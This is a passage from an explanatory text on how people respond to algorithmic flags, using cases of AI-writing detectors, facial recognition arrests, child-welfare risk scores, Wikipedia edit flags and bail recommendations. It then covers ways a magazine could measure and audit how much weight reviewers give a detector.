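
In the experiments of the last section, the researchers knew the right answers and how often the computer was wrong, but a school or police force seldom knows either. Most detailed accounts of real decisions come from lawsuits and news reports about mistakes, so they can show how a flag came to decide a case but not how often that happens. A few studies of official records cover thousands of ordinary decisions, and in some of these studies staff often went against the computer's advice.

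### A grade lowered on a reading of 30.76%

In September 2025, a teacher at a Maryland high school sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot from an AI detector. It gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on a writing assignment in which she described the music she listens to. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* reports that she denied it in a message on the school's online platform and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. When her mother met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen the message. Her mother said that after the meeting the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

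Taken literally, the score of 30.76% meant that she had probably written the assignment herself. Edward Tian, who runs GPTZero, told NPR that any score below 50% from his detector should be read that way. A teacher could justify a penalty on the score alone only if they thought a wrongful penalty was less than half as bad as a missed case of cheating.

The school district doesn't pay for a detector and says it advises teachers during training not to rely on one. The teacher had used the program on their own initiative. There was little other evidence, because it was early in the school year and the teacher had seen little of Ostovitz's writing. The district declined to make the teacher available for an interview, so nobody outside the school knows whether the teacher was short of time. The teacher missed a pupil's message for two months, which could have been due to overwork or an ordinary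 oversight.

John Grady, who teaches near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he looks at the revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If there was little of either, he asks the student about it. He estimates that about three quarters of the students who used AI admit it, and they then rewrite the essay for less credit. He can't easily tell how many of the students who deny it are innocent. But he uses the flag only to decide whose history to check, and the history is evidence that the detector doesn't use.

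University disciplinary procedures give staff more time, but this doesn't guarantee a different result. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes Marley Stevens, a University of North Georgia student whose paper a detector flagged in October 2023. She had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that the university recommended. She received a zero and academic probation, and lost her scholarship because of the effect on her grades. The misconduct and appeals process lasted six months, which was long enough to look at other evidence. The article gives her side but not the university's reasons. The university may have trusted the flag or decided that her use of Grammarly broke the rules.

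### Editors and the flags that writers don't hear about

Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that the flood of machine-written stories had increased his workload by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector, but he thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors, provided the editors check the findings. He wants a suspicious submission to end in "rejection, not an accusation".

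This protects a writer's reputation if the suspicion is wrong. It also prevents her from challenging a flag, because she receives the same rejection as everyone else. Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter who believes she lost a job because of detectors, knew about the flags only because the client mentioned them. She assured the client that she had written the sample herself but didn't argue further, because the job was minor. The client denies that the flags decided the outcome.

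No written rule governed the decision, and nobody had a reason to investigate further. Several detectors had flagged the sample, but they may all have reacted to the same habits of style. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of looking more human.

### Face matches that led to arrests

Police forces commonly say that a facial recognition match is a lead for investigators, not a basis for an arrest. T. K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, said in 2025 that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes two wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition searches by the Jacksonville sheriff's office.

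In the first case, a man in Jacksonville reported that a car he had bought in a parking lot in April 2025 had turned out to be stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Such a figure normally measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that they belong to the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Police still arrested him, and he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

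The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor. The only other known evidence was a photo lineup that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. But a lineup after a face match is weak confirmation. The software picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness may well choose an innocent suspect. Investigators then add photographs of people who resemble the suspect, but he may still look the most like the culprit.

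Suppose, to use invented figures, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect whom police found by other means 10% of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5. The problem is the same as with the reviewer's second detector, which mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

In the second case, police arrested Robert Dillon on an accusation that he had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* summarises his lawsuit. In December 2023, a facial recognition search using grainy footage listed him as a possible match. He denied involvement and lived more than 300 miles away, and witnesses had described the suspect as a regular customer. According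 to the ACLU of Florida, part of the civil liberties organisation that represents him, a search of licence-plate camera records found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. His lawsuit alleges that the investigating officer treated the match as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. No court had established these claims when he sued. If they are true, the judge's approval was a much weaker safeguard, because a judge can't weigh evidence the officer leaves out.

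In an earlier case from Maryland, one match led to charges in three counties. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that banks sent a picture of a fraudster to a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A detective applying for a warrant said he had confirmed the match by comparing her photograph with the suspect's. The comparison could show only that the two women looked alike, which was why the software had selected her. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the charges in the other two counties kept her in jail for another two months after her release from the first county's jail.

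#### How many cases there are

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of a false facial recognition match, as of 10 June 2026, up from 14 in April. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only cases that came to light. A lawyer in a Detroit case told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, and an innocent person who does so may never appear in the count. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a correct match.

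A complaint filed in September 2026 alleges that police in North Dakota used a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

#### Detroit's successive rules

Detroit police tightened their rules in stages after they wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The department told Michigan Public that officers at the time followed only general policies on technology, identification and arrests (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). It then required three people to sign off on each facial recognition match and said that a match could serve only as a tip. In August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, the police chief also required other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

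Robert Williams's lawsuit ended in a June 2024 settlement that set more specific limits. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They may not even hold the lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. A rule requiring only "something besides the match" would allow an arrest based on a match and a lineup, even though the two kinds of evidence overlap.

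The department must also train its officers in the technology's risks and review every case since 2017 in which it used a match to obtain an arrest warrant. It must tell the prosecutor about any case in which police had only a match, or only a match and a lineup, according to a summary by the ACLU (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Under the rules, officers still judge how strong the independent evidence must be.

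### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Its call workers decide which reports to investigate, using what the caller says and the family's official records. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that condenses those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The program also scores how likely each child is to be removed from home. If that score is 18 or more for any child, the program marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

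The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the program, often zeros in place of real entries. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to study how trained staff respond to mistaken scores. It compares recalculated scores with those the workers saw, using data on about 11,800 reports from before and after the program arrived.

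The program clearly influenced the workers. They investigated 71% of the cases whose corrected scores called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the program. But they investigated only 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

The call workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had noticed a real need for help.

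The workers may not have realised that the program had made a mistake. A worker who sees several past reports in a family's records has good reason to investigate regardless of the score. They also didn't correct every mistake, since they still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases. The corrected score is only a prediction too, so some decisions that departed from it may have been right.

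De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the original records, which still had the correct information, and had time to look at them. The workers had also learned to do the job before the program existed. People hired later might have less confidence in their own reading of the records. The researchers couldn't test any of these explanations, because all the workers had the same system.

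Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from patient monitors may stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This can be a mistake even if they judge the alarms' accuracy correctly. Suppose only 5% of alarms are real. A nurse would be right not to start a risky treatment based on one alarm. But if missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as checking a patient unnecessarily, she should check whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%, which means checking after every alarm. On a ward with constant alarms, each check also takes her away from another patient, which raises that threshold. She may then be right to skip some checks, but the hospital should want fewer false alarms or more nurses.

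### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the flag. Researchers can estimate this by comparing cases that narrowly qualified for a flag with cases that narrowly missed one.

Suppose the fiction reviewer's detector flags stories that score above 0.80, and she sees the flag but not the score. Stories that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be about equally likely to be machine-written. If she rejects 10% of the stories at 0.79 and 30% of those at 0.81, the flag probably caused most of the difference. To allow for the slightly higher scores above the cutoff, researchers fit a line to the rejection rates on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

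The comparison is misleading if authors can adjust their stories to score just under the cutoff, or if something else changes at the same score. It also measures the flag's effect only near the cutoff. A flag on a story that scores 0.99 might have less effect, because the reviewer would often have rejected the story anyway.

#### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Volunteers there check recent edits and revert (undo) those that damage an article. An optional tool shows them coloured flags based on a program's score for how likely an edit is to be damaging, with separate cutoffs for "maybe", "likely" and "very likely". The study compared edits with scores within 0.03 of a cutoff and counted those that another person reverted within 48 hours. The table gives the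 estimates for the English edition.

| Flag | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above it | Odds of a revert multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 3.4 |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 2.7 |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% | 1.5 |

The first flag tripled the rate at which volunteers reverted practically identical edits, and the second nearly doubled it. The third row is less reliable because some editions have bots that revert edits automatically at that cutoff.

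These multipliers don't measure how much weight the volunteers gave a flag as evidence. A flag may have convinced someone that a doubtful edit was bad, or only prompted them to read an edit that nobody would otherwise have checked. More than 14 million edits fell near the lowest cutoff alone, far too many to read carefully. If the flag mainly attracted attention, many of the extra reverts could have been correct.

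TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked at how often a third person undid a revert, which suggests that the original edit was acceptable. For editors without an account, the share of reverts that were undone fell slightly at the "likely" cutoff, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and at the "very likely" cutoff, from 3.33% to 2.92%. The share did not clearly change at the lowest cutoff, or for registered editors without a profile page.

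The researchers take the fall as evidence that flagging reduced the false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that volunteers reverted. But the fall was in the share of reverts that were disputed. At the "likely" cutoff, the flag raised the revert rate for people without accounts from 33.5% to 50.2%. Multiplying these rates by the shares above gives about 10 disputed reverts per 1,000 edits without a flag and 14 with one. So although each revert was slightly less likely to be disputed, volunteers probably reverted more good edits. Counting disputed reverts also misses some mistakes, because some wrongly reverted edits go unnoticed and the third person may defer to the same flag.

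The flag also changed whose edits the volunteers reverted. Just below the "likely" cutoff, they reverted 33.5% of edits by people without accounts and 15.5% of those by registered users. Just above it, the figures were 50.2% and 44.5%. Volunteers seem to have treated the lack of an account as a rough warning sign, and to have relied on it less when they had the flag. But at the lowest cutoff, the flag widened the gap between newcomers and established editors. It raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered users without a profile page, and only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. The program itself was biased against people without accounts and, to a lesser extent, against those without profile pages.

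#### Advice to bail judges in Kentucky

A flag that comes with a recommendation can change decisions even if it contains no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this with about 131,000 bail decisions from Kentucky. A court official phones a judge within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case, and the judge decides within a few minutes. The official can also report a risk level from a points system, in which up to 5 points is low, 6 to 13 is moderate, and 14 or more is high.

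In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because defendants with 14 points were also labeled "high" and were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

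Albright also corrects for the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. Part of the 6.2 percentage points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Allowing for this, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points avoided money bail, so the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

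The most revealing cases involve defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges. If someone they released committed a crime, they could say that the legislature had recommended the release.

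This makes it harder to infer from decisions how much weight a signal was given. Suppose a judge expects nine times as much trouble from a release that goes wrong as from jailing someone needlessly. The judge would then jail anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves the trouble from a bad release, that threshold rises to 18%. An observer who saw only the decisions might conclude that the judge had treated the recommendation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in the defendant's favour, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

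Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have accepted the legislature's view that they should jail fewer people, or followed the advice to avoid having to give a reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a paper on bail and judicial elections, supports the idea that blame matters. It found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. An approaching election makes a mistake more damaging to the judge but doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

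Even with this protection, Kentucky's judges went against the recommendation for more than half of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, although the share who avoided money bail rose from 31% to roughly 46%. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were in jail or prison, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the advice. The rise in defendants avoiding money bail is compatible with little change in jail and prison numbers, because Albright studied only the first bail decision and some of the people whom the new law spared from paying would have paid and gone home anyway.

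### How much was due to haste

The records give little direct evidence that overwork caused these mistakes. Police arrested Dillon about eight months after he denied the crime, and Richardson roughly ten months after the car sale, so they had time to phone an employer or check where a suspect had been. An officer with many open cases may still have spent only an hour on each of these, but the reports don't record how long anyone worked on them.

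The studies of Wikipedia and Kentucky don't show how being busy affects the use of flags either. The volunteers and judges had to decide quickly, but neither study compared busy people with people who had more time. In Kentucky the phone calls took a few minutes both before and after the law, so a shortage of time alone can't explain why decisions changed, though it may have made judges more willing to accept a ready-made answer. Only the experiments in the last section varied the time available and measured the effect.

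A lack of rules and training was a clearer problem in some places. Detroit had no specific policy on face matches when its officers arrested Robert Williams. In Maryland, the ACLU's David Rocah blames the state for refusing to specify what police must do after a match, even when it passed a law on the technology in 2024. The law came three years after Kimberlee Williams's arrest, so its gaps can't have caused that arrest, but they could allow another like it.

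In other cases, staff had been cautioned about flags. The Maryland teacher's district advised against relying on detectors, and the Jacksonville sheriff had said publicly that a match was not enough. Such advice leaves staff with a suspicion but no next step. By contrast, Grady has a routine for what to look at when an essay scores above 50%, and Detroit's settlement requires independent evidence before a lineup.

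The effort of disagreeing with the computer also matters, but it doesn't always stop people. Call workers in Allegheny County had to involve a supervisor to disagree, and they still closed a third of the cases marked as mandatory. They already had the family's records and knew how to read them. A detective with only a photograph and a name has to do extra work to check an alibi, and most of the harm from skipping that check falls on the suspect. If the detective considers only the consequences for the police, he will set the threshold for an arrest too low, even if he knows exactly how often the software is wrong.

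Responsibility can also be split among people who each see only part of the case. In Dillon's case, one sheriff's office ran the search, another operated the database, and a third force obtained the warrant. Kimberlee Williams's name came from a stranger on a mailing list. Whoever runs a search may know that the picture was blurred and that the software returned a list of candidates, but the person applying for a warrant may receive only a single name, with no indication of how uncertain the match was.

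## Keeping the weight in use equal to the weight that was set

A fiction magazine can test its detector, decide that a flag should multiply the odds of machine writing by 2.9, and still have reviewers who treat a flag as proof or ignore it. The magazine can try to prevent this by taking steps before a reviewer sees the flag, by choosing what her screen shows, and by bringing in a second reader when she and the detector disagree. Afterwards, it can calculate from its records how much weight she gave the flag. These steps take time, and the evidence for some of them is mixed.

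### A judgement before the flag

The most direct safeguard is to have the reviewer read the story and write down a probability before seeing the detector's result. In the experiments with news stories and alien medicines, people followed the AI less when they had answered first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same order on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight had to enter their diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the results.

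The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom dispute, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw the AI at once. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for those who saw the AI at once, and 94% for the AI alone. Judging first seems to have lowered the weight they gave the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. They also revised only about 5% of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. Revising so rarely does little harm with a flag as weak as the fiction reviewer's, but it would waste most of the evidence from a detector with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds.

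Earlier trials with lay people had mixed results on whether it matters if people answer before seeing the AI's advice. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, while Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy. A previous experiment by Fogliato's own group found no difference in accuracy or in how far people leaned towards the AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a larger benefit. Its participants marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings, using an AI either from the start or only to check their finished work. On the study's measure of improvement over unaided counts, using the AI only as a check scored about four times as high. Participants still tended to prefer having the AI from the start because it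 felt quicker and made them more confident.

The radiologists spent about three minutes on each image in both groups, but their speeds varied so much that a difference of more than a minute could have gone undetected. A fiction reviewer can write down a probability in a few seconds, but she has to read the story first. A magazine that bought the detector to avoid reading would therefore not save the time it hoped to.

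Once the magazine has her estimate, it doesn't always need to show her the flag. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the detector's result can change the right decision only for stories she puts between 26% and 55%. The software could hide the result for all the others, so that she can't give it too much weight. A reviewer curious about the flag could enter 40% every time, but that would be obvious from her records.

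### What the screen shows

The radiologists' screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside every finding at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw this from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. As with the flags on Wikipedia edits, the triangle probably caused much of this jump. But the findings just above the cutoff must also have been somewhat easier to see, because radiologists who judged first reported 25% of the findings in the lower range and 40% in the higher one, and they had settled nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared.

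A magazine could avoid this jump by showing the raw score without a flag, but a reviewer may then read "98% AI" as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. It could instead show the detector's error rates, or the likelihood ratio for that band of scores. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how lay people understand such numbers, mostly in imaginary criminal cases. In many of the experiments, people gave their odds before and after they heard the evidence. The later odds divided by the earlier odds give what the review calls the effective likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the weight in use.

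In nearly all the studies that measured it, people gave the evidence far less weight than its likelihood ratio supported. On average, they often treated a ratio of one million as if it were less than ten. Some discount is sensible, since laboratories make mistakes, but a discount that large would be justified only if a juror expected a false match about one time in ten. One experiment presented evidence with a ratio of 100 as a likelihood ratio, as a 1 in 100 chance of a coincidental match (a kind of false-positive rate), and in words. The median effective ratio was below ten for all three, so neither the error rate nor the likelihood ratio had a clear advantage.

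Explaining the number hardly helped. In another experiment, 7 of 232 people who had heard an explanation multiplied their odds by the ratio they were given, compared with 2 of 272 who had not. These figures leave out people who started from even odds, because for them multiplying by the ratio and repeating it as their final odds give the same answer. Among the people counted, 13% of those with the explanation and 17% of those without it repeated the ratio. A fiction reviewer who made that mistake would put every flagged story at 74%, whatever her earlier estimate.

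People can misread weak evidence more often when it is described in words than in numbers. One scale from European forensic institutes describes a ratio between 2 and 10 as "weak support", which would include the reviewer's flag, at 2.9. In one experiment, 64% of people told that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a claim became less inclined to believe it, compared with 13% of those given a number. A label such as "weak evidence of AI" could therefore make some reviewers less suspicious of a flagged story. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not yet show which format is best. Most of the ratios tested were also far above 2.9, so the results don't show that reviewers would underweight this flag.

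#### Warnings and reasons

*Check the box!* (2023) tested whether a warning makes people check a program's output. Ninety-three people, mostly students, used a dashboard that rated job applicants to choose five of ten for each of two posts. The researchers had planted three wrong ratings in each set of ten. Participants in one group read that similar systems can make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Those in another read that the law required them to verify the ratings and made them responsible for the decision.

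On the first task, people with the error warning opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. On the second, they spent about twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they didn't choose significantly more suitable applicants: they got about 4.4 of 5 right on both tasks, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 in the control group. They did rate their own decisions more highly. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

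The control group was already doing well, which left little room for improvement. The extra checking on the second task was also misdirected at the transcripts, when the planted errors were visible only in the applicants' profiles. The warning gave no error rate, so readers couldn't know how much to discount a rating. The researchers recommend repeating such warnings regularly. They also suggest planting errors in working systems and pointing them out when staff miss them, since people react more strongly to errors they have experienced.

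Showing people evidence without a verdict may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI in cases where it was not very confident. Seeing search results and the evidence the AI had found made them more accurate when its verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they didn't raise accuracy overall. Written arguments are riskier. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that an AI's written reasoning made people more likely to repeat its mistakes in decisions about tutoring, while highlighting passages had no notable effect. A detector that can't explain its flags provides no such evidence, but an editor could still check the flagged passages for invented quotations.

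If the reviewer has already recorded an estimate, the software can do the multiplication for her. If she enters 20% and the detector flags the story, the screen shows 42%. None of these studies tested such a screen. The closest was a chart that listed the final probability for each starting probability, and the review found no such aid that consistently brought people closer to the right weight. A reviewer could still ignore the 42%, but she would have to enter a different number, and the magazine could ask her why.

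### When the reviewer and the detector disagree

Even a reviewer who judges first has to decide what to do when the detector contradicts her. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking that decision away from her. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

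Let *h* be the chance that a person judges a case correctly and *a* the chance that the AI does. If all the errors are independent, the accuracy of this method is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

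Under ordinary advice, the first person resolves the disagreement herself. Let *r* be the share of correct advice she accepts when she disagrees with it, and *w* the share of wrong advice. Her accuracy is then

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*

Across the study's ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they accepted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Suppose people alone are right 70% of the time.

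| | Second person breaks the tie | Ordinary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 54% | 54% |
| Only the first person right, and her answer stands | 11% | 13% |
| Only the AI right, and its answer stands | 16% | 8% |
| Total accuracy | 81% | 75% |

The tiebreak does better than advice because the second person has no first answer to defend, so she sides with a correct AI far more often than someone who has just disagreed with it. In the real data, which covered medical images, fake videos, online reviews and other material, the average gain over advice was smaller, at 4.5 percentage points, and ranged from 0.2 to 6.6. Cases that misled the AI often misled people too, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreak did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice.

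The tiebreak also does worse than ordinary advice when people are poor judges and the AI is good. On one set of hotel reviews, people could tell genuine reviews from fake ones only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula puts the tiebreak's accuracy here at 69%. Ordinary advice does better than that once people accept more than about half of the AI verdicts they disagree with, and its accuracy would reach 87% if they accepted all of them. Seven versions of this experiment gave people explanations, and in three of those, people did better than the tiebreak would have.

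A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, so 100 cases would require 122 to 149 human judgements. The comparison doesn't show what ordinary advice could achieve with the same extra labour. Berger and colleagues also simulated the tiebreaks from judgements that people had made separately. In a real office, the second reader would know that the first reader and the detector had disagreed, and might guess which had given which answer.

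The method has a bigger problem for the fiction magazine. It works like a majority vote among two people and a program, so it gives a detector's verdict as much influence as a person's, however weak the detector is. It also ignores the base rate. Suppose a reviewer suspects 70% of machine-written stories and 30% of human ones, and 5% of submissions are machine-written. If she suspects a story and the detector independently flags it, the chance of machine writing is only 26%, yet the method would reject the story without asking anyone else because the two agree. If a second reviewer also suspected it independently, that would raise the chance only to 45%. If the reviewer and the detector both clear a story, the chance is under 2%. The magazine could safely accept stories that both clear, but it should ask for drafts or other evidence before it rejects any.

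### Auditing the weight in use

Suppose a reviewer puts a story at 30%, sees a flag and moves to 80%. Her odds have gone from 0.43 to 4, so she has acted as if the flag had a ratio of 9.3. She gave it a weight of 9.7 decibans, about twice its measured weight of 4.6. One story proves little, because she may have reread it and noticed something new, so an audit needs records of many such cases.

| Record | Use in the audit |
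|---|---|
| Estimate before the result appears | Gives the prior |
| Flag, pass or no result, with the detector's version and cutoff | Identifies the measured weight that applies |
| Estimate afterwards, and the decision | Gives the posterior and the threshold |
| Whether the software hid the result | Separates the flag's effect from second thoughts |
| The story's true origin, if known, and how anyone established it | Allows a check of the error rates |

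The simplest estimate of the weight in use is the average change in decibans over the flagged stories. If 40 flagged stories moved by 9.7 decibans on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval runs from about 7.8 to 11.6, which is a ratio between 6 and 14 and well above 2.9. Reviewers should avoid entering 0% or 100%, because neither has a finite value in decibans. The magazine should also hide the detector's result on a random tenth of stories and still ask for a second estimate. If reviewers move up by 2 decibans on stories flagged without their knowledge, only 7.7 of the 9.7 come from seeing the flag.

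The auditor has to compare the weight in use with the weight measured for the same kind of story. If a story already struck the reviewer as oddly smooth, for example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, or 1.8 decibans. The magazine should also calculate the weight in use for each reviewer, because an average can hide opposite errors. If one reviewer ignores every flag and another counts each one twice, their average weight will still be correct.

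Researchers often use regression, which estimates how much a final judgement changes with each of the things that went into it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, return to the experiment in which pathologists estimated percentages of tumour cells. They predict each final estimate from the pathologist's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own, and its influence was greater under time pressure. The magazine can do the same in decibans:

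final estimate = constant + *b* × first estimate + *c* × flag

Here a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. If *b* is close to 1, *c* is the difference in weight between a flag and a pass, which should be about 5.5 decibans for this detector (4.6 for the flag plus 0.9 for the pass). Rosbach and colleagues caution that the method works poorly when the person and the program use the same information, because their estimates then rise and fall together.

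Some reviewers will record a first estimate but no second one before they accept or reject a story. If the magazine's threshold is 90%, a flag should lead to rejection only for stories that started at 76% or more. Reviewers who reject flagged stories that started at 50% are acting as if the flag had a ratio of 9. They may instead have lowered their threshold because they can cite the flag if an author complains, much as the recommendation may have protected Kentucky's bail judges. Both explanations fit the same decisions, but a second estimate is usually enough to tell them apart.

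How often a reviewer agrees with the detector doesn't show how much weight they give it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can agree with an accurate system simply by complying with it. Someone who rejects most flagged stories may also have suspected them before seeing the flags. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses a better comparison, between reviewers with and without AI help on the same default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The study counted over-reliance only where the AI was wrong, the assisted reviewer followed it and the unassisted reviewer was right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. This comparison requires known answers and two sets of reviewers.

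### When nobody knows the true answer

A magazine can measure how much a flag changes a reviewer's odds without knowing who wrote the story, but working out how much it should change them requires knowing the author. Magazines rarely find out for certain. If a magazine instead records every rejected story as machine-written, and its reviewers reject mainly flagged stories, the detector will appear to be right almost every time, because its own flags led to the records.

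The result is spoiled even if the flag influences only some of the investigator's labels. Suppose a machine wrote 50 of 1,000 stories, and the detector flags 13 of those and 86 of the 950 human ones. The investigator checks every story and labels them all correctly, except for 26 of the 86, which she labels machine-written because of the flag. In her records, the detector flagged 39 of 76 machine-written stories and 60 of 924 human ones. The detector then appears 7.9 times as likely to flag a machine-written story as a human one, when the true ratio is 2.9. A reviewer who greatly overrates the flag would therefore pass the audit.

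Whoever establishes a story's origin should therefore not know what the detector reported. If nobody can establish it, the magazine should record the origin as "unknown" and not count the story as human or machine-written. Leaving out the unknown stories can also distort the rates if the origin of flagged stories is easier to establish than that of others. The magazine can supplement its records by adding stories of known origin to the queue and telling reviewers in advance that it does this. These stories test the detector and the reviewers together, but each takes as long to review as a real submission, so twenty a month adds noticeably to the reviewers' work.

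### When to measure again, and when to stop

The magazine should repeat its test whenever the vendor releases a new version, the cutoff changes, or the magazine starts to receive a new kind of submission, such as translations. Vendors don't always announce changes, so the magazine can also run the detector every month on the same 200 old human stories. An unchanged detector should normally flag the same 18 stories. If it flags different ones, the magazine needs to measure both rates again.

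That check can't reveal a change in machine writing, so when a popular new chatbot appears, the magazine should generate some stories with it. If the detector flags only 10% of them, a flag has a ratio of 1.1 for that chatbot and is almost no evidence that the chatbot wrote a story.

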